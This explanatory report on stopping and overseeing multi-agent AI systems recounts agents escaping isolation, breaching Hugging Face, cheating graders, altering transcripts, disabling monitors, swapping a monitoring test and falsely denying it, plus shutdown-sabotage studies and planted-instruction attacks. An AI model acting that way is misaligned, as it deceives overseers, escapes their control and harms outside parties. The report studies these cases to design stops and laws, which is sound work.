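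Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the agents' separate verdicts only when they conflict, explaining why they conflict, and stating how reliable the system is in such cases. The insurer could calculate that reliability from its own records and show, for example, "In 4 of the last 20 cases like this, the objection was right." The display should not show "two of three agents agree", since people tend to treat agreement as proof. Mishra and colleagues haven't tested their suggestions, so the insurer should try them on old claims first and count how many errors handlers catch with and without them.

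### Staged, trivial and manipulative objections

If the software requires a minority report for every decision, agents will supply one whether or not they disagree, so it should accept "no objection" as a complete answer. If an objection names neither a consequence nor a way to check it, the software can log it without sending it to a person. This will sometimes hold back a real doubt that an agent can't yet explain, so somebody should read a random sample of the log.

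Wrong objections can do harm even when they are sincere. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, a dissenter often kept people from accepting a correct majority. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier design for an AI devil's advocate, warns that amplifying minority opinions without validating them may introduce new biases. At the insurer, an assessment agent that underestimates repairs in old houses would keep delaying their residents' claims with wrong objections. The insurer should track how often handlers uphold each agent's objections for each kind of claim.

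An outsider can also produce objections on purpose by hiding instructions in a document. These might direct an agent to object to a rival builder's quotes, or to flag everything until the handlers stop reading. Tsuchiya and Baba point out that anyone who can copy AI agents can create an artificial majority, and copies can create an artificial minority in the same way. If two copies of one agent read the same planted instructions, they satisfy the two-flag rule. The software should therefore count copies of the same agent as one.

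The rate of objections can reveal some of this. In the example with five reviewers, each agent should flag about 6% of actions. One that suddenly flags 20% may be faulty or under attack, or it may have found a real wave of bad claims. A handler can distinguish these cases by checking 20 of the flagged claims, of which about four would be bad at the normal rates. If none are, the operator should only let the agent give advice, not pause payments, until someone finds the cause.

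## What happens when agents do not cooperate with the safety nets?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got around the barriers meant to keep them apart and rebuilt a communication channel that staff had removed. They then attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The incident tested circuit breakers, human override and dissent presentation on agents that were evading their limits.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's own technical report. For the METR investigation, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote as it worked.

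### A message board that came back

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into one program in a sealed-off environment and retrieve a hidden code as proof. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

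These agents had no official way to communicate, but they all installed software from the same internal store. From May onwards, agents discovered they could leave notes for one another there, and some reached the internet through it. People at OpenAI noticed parts of this several times.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July outage were still unaware of the board |
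| 27 June | An alert led staff to ExploitGym agents that were probing the internal network | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
| 4–6 July | The store broke down under the agents' traffic, and staff found that somebody had gained administrator rights | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and closed the known flaw |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity on internal accounts | Staff began to stop the tests |

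Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The rebuild in early July also wiped the message board as a side effect. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had a new board. According to OpenAI, the research model had been trained while the old board existed, and training had rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. Deleting the messages therefore did not remove the model's tendency to use such channels.

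On 10 July, an agent on the new board found working Hugging Face logins that somebody had exposed on the internet, and the next day agents got into the company's servers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on it for at least four hours beforehand.

They did so because they misunderstood how they would be graded. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, the agents had worked out the hidden codes by cheating, but they believed a grader would read their transcripts and reject codes obtained that way. They hoped Hugging Face's data would reveal how the grading worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed.

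### HOLD, VETO and STOP

The agents developed their own form of override. They posted HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a plan and STOP to end an activity, mostly so that they wouldn't damage one another's work. METR counted about 3,800 coordination messages, a category that also includes messages that claimed tasks or announced plans.

Sometimes this worked as well as a human approval procedure. In one case, a team lost a file it depended on, and the agent responsible for the file didn't answer. A second agent had a spare copy but hesitated, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write the file. It looked up what the team had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. When the first agent came back, it thanked the second.

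In another case, an agent proposed a riskier action, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when none came. Others complained that agents ignored their requests to pause. All of these signals were only text, so they had the same weakness as a stop order typed into a chat. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action, 19 agents began to sign their messages cryptographically. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

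These signals could also override an agent's own caution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that the user hadn't asked for this. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline.

### Objections that never reached a person

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR does not report how many questioned taking part. It checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for such statements, found that they were common there, and found one agent that refused to join. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the logins. A third wrote that the attack was out of scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

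The last remark resembles the results of the conformity experiments, though these agents were not a random sample. They had mostly come to the board because they were already looking for a way to cheat.

One objection did change what an agent did. The agent had gained access to an e-mail account and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher to request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed this as social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access), and the first agent dropped the idea. Judging by its name, the agent that objected had itself helped to break into Hugging Face by finding the exposed logins and the first way into the company's servers.

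METR also searched all the transcripts for agents that considered warning people. It found between three and six, fewer than one in 200, and none went through with it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no way to do it: "We can notify? No user." A few posted warnings on the message board instead, where only other agents would read them.

A reporting channel might have helped the agents that saw no way to warn anyone, but judging by the numbers, few would have used it. Nobody has tested how often these models report when they have an easy way to do so. The agents' written reasoning contained much more evidence, since many stated that what they were doing was out of scope. Software that searched for such statements could have alerted people without the agents' help.

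### Altered records

An operator who investigates an incident relies on the record of what the agents did. METR found that agents had altered part of that record in at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, so that it showed a false result or a command that had not run. All the alterations it found were small tests. They were aimed at fooling an imagined grader, and METR found only weak and rare signs of intent to deceive people. It could not rule out subtler alterations.

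OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since METR got its transcripts from OpenAI, but they could both be true if the monitors use a different log. Either way, the alterations are a reason to keep the separate log of network traffic that the NCSC recommends.

METR's three-person team could not read all 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so it gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. In one transcript, an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-looking description. The copy of Sol that analysed the transcript did not clearly state that this was deceptive. A second copy then suggested that the first may have overstated how serious this was, partly because the other agents had approved the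 change. METR found no proof that the model had lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

### Who stopped the attack?

Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR ranked as the most important coordinators had stopped. METR suspects some outside process ended them but doesn't know which. The attack continued without them, and about a day later other agents copied private source code from Hugging Face.

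Hugging Face ended the attack by locking the agents out on 13 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. An alert about a later attack on OpenAI's own systems led to this discovery. Staff began to stop the tests about five and a half hours after that alert, and in the meantime the agents gained administrator control of a research cluster.

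OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down every job that used the research model's family. But staff later found one more version still in use and shut it down on 29 July.

On 19 July, agents running on a different model found key material that the first agents had left in the shared store and used it to regain administrator rights. Stopping the agents is therefore not enough to make a system safe. Somebody also has to save a copy of their notes, files and stolen logins for the investigation, then clear out the originals.

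The attack was slow enough for people to have stopped it. On 11 July, eleven and a half hours passed between the first leak of secrets from a Hugging Face server and the first command an agent ran there. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody responds to the alert.

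OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But an attack is easier to recognise once it has been studied, and the next one may look different.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents doing ordinary engineering work had disabled parts of the system that monitors for misbehaviour. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives the fullest account.

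In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to gather employee feedback from the chat service Slack and not to post anything there. When the monitoring software stalled, the agent at first decided that the ban on posting didn't cover automatic safety alerts. Its sub-agent agreed and warned against silencing them. The main agent then changed its mind and ordered the sub-agent to suppress the alerts, and the sub-agent complied. The monitor kept recording but no longer alerted anyone. The researcher learned only that the agent had sent no messages.

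The sub-agent was right but in the minority, and the agent it objected to could overrule it. If software had copied the sub-agent's warning to the researcher, the researcher could have settled the question in seconds.

In the second case, a clear rule got weaker as agents passed it on. Another agent had told the main agent never to disable the monitor. When the main agent delegated the work, it asked only for monitoring "as appropriate" to the code it was copying. Both agents took this as permission to leave the monitor out. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence. When the user asked whether the agent had removed the monitor, it falsely said no.

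Neither run stopped automatically. OpenAI had not put either case in its highest severity class, the only one that alerts the security team immediately. OpenAI had also seen several monitored agents start new jobs with monitoring switched off. It has since told its automatic reviewer to block attempts to disable monitoring, and plans to terminate any type of job that can't be shown to have adequate monitoring.

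### Can a stop teach agents to avoid being stopped?

In 2025 tests by Palisade Research, some OpenAI models occasionally sabotaged a script that would have shut them down, despite instructions to allow the shutdown (Live Science, *OpenAI's 'smartest' AI model was explicitly told to shut down*). A theory that predates today's agents explains one way that reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn rewards, could produce such behaviour.

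*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside to carry boxes in. Half the time it rains, and a person has to stop the robot and bring it back inside. Suppose sorting earns 2 points and carrying earns 3. With the interruptions, going outside earns only 1.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. Its owner meant to protect it from the rain but unintentionally changed which task it does. If the robot could disable the stop button, it might learn to do that instead.

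Whether this happens depends on how the robot calculates the value of an action. One standard method, Q-learning, moves its estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the immediate reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action a′ in the next situation s′. Once the robot is outside, the best next action is to carry a box, worth 3 points. Q-learning uses that value even if a person interrupts the robot before it can do so. Ignoring the discount for later rewards, it therefore still values going outside at 3.

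Another method, Sarsa, uses the value of the action that actually came next. That action is worth 3 points half the time and nothing otherwise, so Sarsa's estimate is 1.5 and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns the same behaviour as it would without interruptions, provided it can still explore enough. They also showed that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible.

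With several learners, protecting only the one that people interrupt isn't enough. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two robots have to lift a long box together, for 3 points each. People interrupt the first robot half the time, so half of the second robot's lifts fail even though nobody interrupts it. If the second robot sees only its own actions and rewards, it values lifting at 1.5 points and goes back to sorting.

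If the second robot can see what the first one does, it can keep separate values for "we both lift" and "I lift alone", and interruptions don't distort either one. If it can't, the paper's solution is to tell each learner when another has been interrupted and have it discard what it observed at those moments.

This suggests that companies that train agents in groups should be careful about how they score a run that people have halted. If every agent in a halted run gets zero, the training may reward whatever makes a halt less likely, including hiding problems. It is safer to penalise the agent that broke a rule and leave the halt itself out of the score.

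The theorems don't cover everything that language models do. Even after a model's training ends, agents running on it can learn from what happens to one another by reading about it. On the ExploitGym board, an agent tried to force its own machine to restart and then fell silent. Within minutes, others posted warnings not to try the same thing. That agent had stopped itself by accident, but agents could share news of a human stop in the same way, and discarding training data wouldn't prevent that. A model that has never been interrupted may also work out from its instructions that it can't finish a task if somebody stops it.

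### Persistence, poor configuration or a conflict with oversight?

OpenAI's figures support the view that the July agents were too persistent with tasks they couldn't solve. Its models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join the board.

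According to thezvi in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, OpenAI had seen a similar problem before. It had trained another internal model to work for long periods without giving up, and its persistence led to unwanted behaviour. Because only a few people used that model, under monitoring, OpenAI could pause access, strengthen the safeguards and then restore access.

If persistence is the cause, one remedy is to accept "this task is impossible" as a valid answer. Agents might then give up on tasks that are merely hard, so the operator would have to include some hard tasks it knows are solvable and check how often agents abandon them.

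A second explanation is poor configuration. OpenAI gave a persistent model impossible tasks, a shared service with security flaws and fewer safeguards than usual. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software from its products, and the tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in the same proportion, there would have been about 7 instead of 700. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less, especially since some of the 700 joined only because others had. But a single agent set up the main message board, so a low rate isn't enough when tens of thousands of agents run at once.

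The most worrying possibility is that the models have a tendency to escape oversight. The altered records, disabled monitors and false denial fit this reading. In July, though, nearly all the reasons the agents gave concerned the grader. METR analyzed 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the grading system. Many agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their own runs, to gather information for the other agents. That is hard to reconcile with a general drive to avoid being shut down.

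Persistence and poor configuration explain the July case fairly well. The October case is harder to explain, because the agents were doing routine work that they could have finished with the monitoring in place. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI considers "benign" over-persistence a possible explanation. An agent may have followed an instruction too literally, for example by treating a safety alert as a forbidden message. But this doesn't explain why the second agent denied what it had done. These two cases came to light because they went wrong, so they can't show how common such behaviour is.

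CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* reports that OpenAI admits it has no satisfying explanation for the behavior and is trying to determine whether the models were overzealous or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. Its plans include paired tests. One useful pair would give agents the same job twice, once with a safety monitor in the way and once with an equally inconvenient component unrelated to oversight. If agents remove both equally often, they are probably just clearing obstacles, but if they remove the monitor more often, they are reacting to oversight itself.

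In the meantime, an operator can keep the monitor and its list of recipients in a system that the agents don't have permission to change. That might well have prevented both October cases. It would have been less reliable in July, when agents gained administrator rights through flaws that nobody knew about. Hugging Face could still lock them out without cooperation from the agents or OpenAI, because it controlled its own logins and servers.

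## Who has the authority to stop agents and to restart them?

In July 2026, Hugging Face could lock OpenAI's attacking agents out of its servers but couldn't switch them off. OpenAI could, but it didn't trace the attack to its own agents until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The organisation that notices the harm often can't stop the agents causing it, and the law rarely settles what duties that organisation and the agents' operator have to each other.

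### How far one organisation can reach

Reid and colleagues sort multi-agent systems into three tiers, according to how much governance the agents' owners have in common.

| Tier | Example | Who can halt what |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | An insurer's own claims agents | The insurer can halt every agent |
| Federated governance | Agents of several insurers and their customers in one marketplace | Each owner can halt its own agents, and the marketplace can bar any agent from trading there |
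| Open environments | A customer's personal agent that deals with many companies over the internet | Each party can halt its own agent or refuse to deal with another, but nobody can halt the whole |

A marketplace's rules can specify who may suspend whose agent, and for what reasons. But a suspended agent keeps running on its owner's computers and may move to another marketplace. On the open internet, an insurer may not know whom to contact about an agent. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a proposed US bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would direct the country's standards institute to write guidelines for tracking agents and verifying who built them.

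Stopping something without an owner can require many organisations to cooperate. According to Perez, containing Conficker, a worm that spread between computers from late 2008, took voluntary cooperation between antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that register web addresses. One participant recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

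The insurer probably rents both the model and the computers, so it has less control over even its own agents than the table suggests. Perez, a law professor, lists six places where somebody could stop a running agent.

| Where to stop it | Who usually controls this | Why the stop may be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other software may still carry out earlier instructions |
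| Connections to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent's program may find another route |
| The server running the agent's program | That company or its cloud provider | Somebody can start the program again elsewhere |
| The servers running the model | Model provider | The program keeps running, with requests already sent |
| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls limit who can buy chips, not what buyers do with them |
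| The electricity | Utility or data centre | Changes made elsewhere remain, and logs may be damaged |

The July attack added a seventh place, the shared software store that the agents used as a message board. No law in Perez's survey requires anyone to coordinate a halt across several of these places. He proposes that the law require a stopping plan before deployment, and that the plan bind every company whose help would be needed to stop the agents. Until such a law exists, the insurer can write a similar plan into its contracts, with an emergency contact at each supplier and a time limit for acting.

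### Who may stop agents, and on what evidence?

A working stop switch determines only what can be interrupted. Perez argues that somebody must also decide who may use it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. The answers differ among older technologies.

| Technology | Who may stop it | Enough evidence | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalator | Anybody present | A visible danger | Everybody's |
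| Chemical plant | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | Limits set in advance | Certified experts' and officials' |
| Railway | Passengers raise the alarm, and drivers and controllers respond | Signals listed in rulebooks | Passengers' and staff's |
| AI agents | Developer, user company and infrastructure companies, each for its own part | Mostly the company's own judgement | Split among developer, user company and customers |

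Who may stop a system depends on how much harm a mistaken stop can do. An escalator is usually safe to stop, but an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can cause the explosion it was meant to prevent. California responded to a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery by requiring refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the operator in charge of a unit order one.

Pausing an insurer's payments is closer to stopping an escalator, so the insurer can be more generous and let any claims handler do it. Suppose a pause costs $5,000 in overtime and complaints. If it comes halfway through the morning on which the copied intake agents overpay $1.16 million, it saves $580,000. A pause is worthwhile when

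p > C / H

where p is the probability that something is really wrong, C is the cost of the pause and H is the loss it would prevent. Here the threshold is $5,000 / $580,000, or about 0.9%. A handler who sees one chance in fifty of a serious fault should therefore pause the payments without waiting for proof. At a hospital or a power company, C may be as large as H, and then a vague suspicion isn't enough.

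People don't always use the authority they have. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but Perez cites research in which they did so only about 3% of the time. Publicity may help and costs little, although the evidence here is a single case. After the fatal escalator accident near Boston, the transit authority ran a campaign reminding riders about the stop buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman that July, someone used the button within about two minutes.

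When more people have the authority to stop agents, an impostor has more people to impersonate. Perez describes a case in which a stranger changed his display name to match that of an agent's owner. The agent followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrator rights. The insurer's pause button should therefore require a staff login and act directly on the payment system, so that the agent never has to judge whether an order is genuine.

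### What has stopped harmful AI so far?

Perez examined the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses, to find out how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents. AI was incidental to the harm in 187 of them, which left 1,213.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
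|---|---|
| Nothing | 972 |
| A private decision, such as withdrawing a product | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 |

About 80% of the incidents ended without a stop. Built-in cutoffs accounted for 13% of the stops, and institutions for most of the rest. For example, US aviation authorities grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes.

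In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, one was available but nobody used it. A stop would have been possible in the other 632, but Perez attributes its absence to a lack of legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and a lack of technology in 126. The pattern reversed for systems that acted with little supervision, where technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases.

That reversal would matter a great deal for multi-agent systems, but the study provides very little evidence about groups of language-model agents, though it provides some about AI in general. Only six of the 30 cases involved software agents, while most of the others involved vehicles and robots. The data also end in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack.

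The 80% covers incidents in which nobody interrupted a harm in progress, including some in which the company responded afterwards. For example, a shopping-mall security robot knocked into a small child, and the mall took its robots out of service within days. Perez counts this as no stop because the harm was already over. Stops that prevented any harm from occurring are also less likely to appear in a database of harms.

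Using two models as coders has the advantage of exposing doubtful cases. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since most incidents fall into the same category. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

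Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for what stopped the system, which implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance, and 0.32 for feasibility. Both values are modest, although kappa tends to look low when one category dominates.

Agreement between the models doesn't guarantee a right answer, because models sometimes make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed and changed their shared answer in five. These incidents were chosen from the harder and more serious cases, so that rate can't be applied to the whole set.

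The finding that most stops fail for lack of a clear right to act is the weakest of the main results. Perez classified deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by rule, because the main things missing were a duty and a remedy that works across borders. Someone who thinks the main problem is that software can't reliably detect such content would classify many of those cases as technical. The 80% figure is much more robust, since settling the disputed cases the other way would only raise it to about 86%.

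### What the law requires

Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two laws in South Korea, two sets of rules in China, one law in Vietnam and one in California. He counted enacted laws even if they weren't yet in force.

The figure of seven out of forty slightly understates the law's coverage, because thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that address much the same problem, and others are voluntary standards or company policies that couldn't bind anyone by themselves. But only three of the seven deal with a system that is already running. The other four stop a service, an information flow or one customer's licence.

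Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies a high-risk system to build in a way to halt it. The company that uses the system must assign people to oversee it. If the user company has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must suspend its own use and inform the supplier and the public authorities, which cannot operate the halt control themselves.

Authorities can restrict a high-risk system or take it off the market, and the European Commission can require a company to withdraw a general-purpose model. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These powers could end a long-running problem, but they are too slow for a runaway agent. The EU AI Act allows days for reporting serious incidents, and it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

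Under the Act, responsibility can also move away from the company able to stop the system. A firm that puts its name on another company's high-risk system takes on the supplier's duties, even though the original company may still run the model. The Act requires the original company to give the firm technical access for certifying the system, but does not require access for stopping it.

South Korea comes closer to having a public emergency stop. The head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has a good reason not to. Perez doubts this would work in a real emergency, because no particular agency is in charge. Vietnam's law is more complete. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities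 can also order a suspension.

The United States has no AI law that lets the government halt a running system. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. A voluntary accord that the White House and six AI companies signed in September 2026 doesn't mention halting.

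Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published policies stating when they would delay development or withhold a model, but Perez found none that provides for halting a model already in use.

### A stop that went further than the order

The US government had no law on stopping AI, so it used an export rule in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with filters that sent risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use Mythos 5.

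On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the filters but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a legal process "grounded in technical facts".

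The two sides disagreed about the evidence and about who should have the final say, and no law settled either point. The order also affected more users than it concerned, for a purely technical reason. A company that can only cut off all its users at once will do so even when an order concerns a few of them, so a narrow stop needs preparation, just as a fast one does. To cut off only the users concerned, Anthropic would have needed reliable records of its users' nationality, which raises privacy problems.

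The models came back in stages. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 by 26 June. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Access returned on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

A company whose agents ran on Fable 5 would have lost them for nearly three weeks through no fault of its own. It could have switched to an older model, but its thresholds, instructions and tests would have been designed for Fable 5. An operator that depends on a single model should therefore test a substitute beforehand and know which tasks people can take over.

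### The bills in Congress

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would replace such improvisation with a standing power. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July. It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off particular users or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

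The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident". These incidents include sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, pursuing a goal that neither the developer nor the operator intended, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. A company that received an order would have to preserve the model and its records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. The government would then verify that the company had complied.

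Disobeying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At the maximum, a company at the revenue threshold would lose a year's AI revenue in 25 days. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and then go to court, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) cites the June withdrawal and the Hugging Face attack to justify the bill. It isn't clear that the bill would have applied to either. In the June case, somebody had found a way around a filter, but there was no known death, damage or sabotage, and the model wasn't pursuing a goal of its own. In the Hugging Face attack in July, the agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and the bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing".

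A court might decide that the exclusion ends when agents escape from the test, since the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". In addition, most of the July agents ran on an unreleased model, while the bill is aimed at companies that make such technology available to others. If Congress wants to cover attacks like this one, it should limit the exclusion to tests whose effects stay inside the test environment and extend the bill to models that companies use only internally.

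Other bills divide the authority differently. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require companies to install a switch but let them decide when to use it. *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy tried in September to pass the bill without a vote, which requires every senator's consent, and that Senator Rand Paul objected. According to WLRN, the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

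As of early October, Congress had enacted none of them. Any that haven't passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their supporters would have to reintroduce them.

### Should the law require a shutdown switch?

Supporters of the bill argue that no US law now guarantees that a developer can shut down its own model. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters favoured such a requirement, but people who favour an off switch may disagree about who should control it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, compares the switch to the brakes that let cars go fast. Companies might trust agents with more work if they knew someone could stop the agents.

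The June episode is a stronger argument for a dedicated law than the poll is. Even without such a law, the government stopped a model, using a rule written for another purpose and without publishing its reasons. A dedicated law could at least require the government to give reasons and set a deadline for review.

A shutdown order raises concerns about continuity for businesses that depend on these models, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Under the House bill they wouldn't, because it covers only the largest developers. But if the doctors' software runs on one of those developers' models, it could stop working when that model is shut down.

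The House bill partly addresses this concern. It directs the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. But it does not require the government to try those measures before a full shutdown. Hospitals and utilities would also need their own fallback, since even a justified stop leaves them without the service.

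A government could also misuse a switch against a company it dislikes, and an attacker who got hold of it could shut down thousands of businesses at once. Requiring published reasons and quick court review addresses misuse by governments. To guard against attackers, a company could require two people to approve a full shutdown, while letting one person suspend a single account. This slows the largest stops a little, which seems reasonable when they affect millions of users.

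Another objection is that a switch may not reach every copy. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that capable models can resist by copying themselves across the internet, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught models trying all three. It is uncertain how often models would resist in ordinary use. Perez cites experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown in up to 97% of runs. But in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance to shutdown was about 16%, one of the lowest rates for any kind of misbehaviour it measured.

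Once a developer publishes a model for download, it can't switch off the copies on other people's computers, and a court can't easily verify that those copies have been deleted. When the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete its face-recognition models in 2021, it relied on a sworn statement from the company. A compulsory switch would therefore work best for models that people can use only through the developer's servers.

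These limits favour containing agents locally. As Perez points out, whoever controls an account can stop the program that carries out a model's requests, whatever the model produces. Hugging Face did this in July without a government order and without knowing whose agents they were. No other company lost its service as a result.

For most incidents, local containment will be faster and do less damage than a national shutdown order. But it protects only the organisation that uses it. Agents locked out of one company can still attack another, which may have no security team, until someone stops them at the source. It is therefore worth requiring developers to maintain a working way to stop their agents, mainly for cases where the harm reaches many organisations at once. This requirement would be useful even if the shutdown didn't reach every copy, just as a car recall is useful even if some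 owners don't bring their cars back.

### Who decides that agents may restart?

The House bill doesn't specify when an order ends, what the company must prove before restarting, or who decides whether it has proved it. Perez found the same gap in all forty instruments. Without these terms, a company may stay closed long after it has fixed the fault, or reopen before anyone understands it.

He proposes that every emergency order should name the activity it stops and expire after a short period unless the government shows again that the order is necessary. The order should also state the conditions for resuming the activity and who may certify that the company has met them.

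The conditions for restarting need to match the cause of the stop. In June, Anthropic blocked the one demonstrated way around its filters, which addressed the government's stated concern but couldn't rule out other methods. When OpenAI restarted its tests in early July, it had fixed the flaw it knew about but not the model's tendency to improvise communication channels, so the message board came back.

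An insurer may have to decide when to restart payments after a handler pauses them because the intake agent misreads quotes with two prices. Correcting the agent's instruction isn't enough to justify restarting. The insurer could first test the agent on quotes it hasn't seen before, with people checking the results and without making any payments. If the agent makes no mistakes on n typical quotes, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/n. After 60 correct quotes, the error rate could still be almost 5%, and it takes about 300 to bring that limit below 1%.

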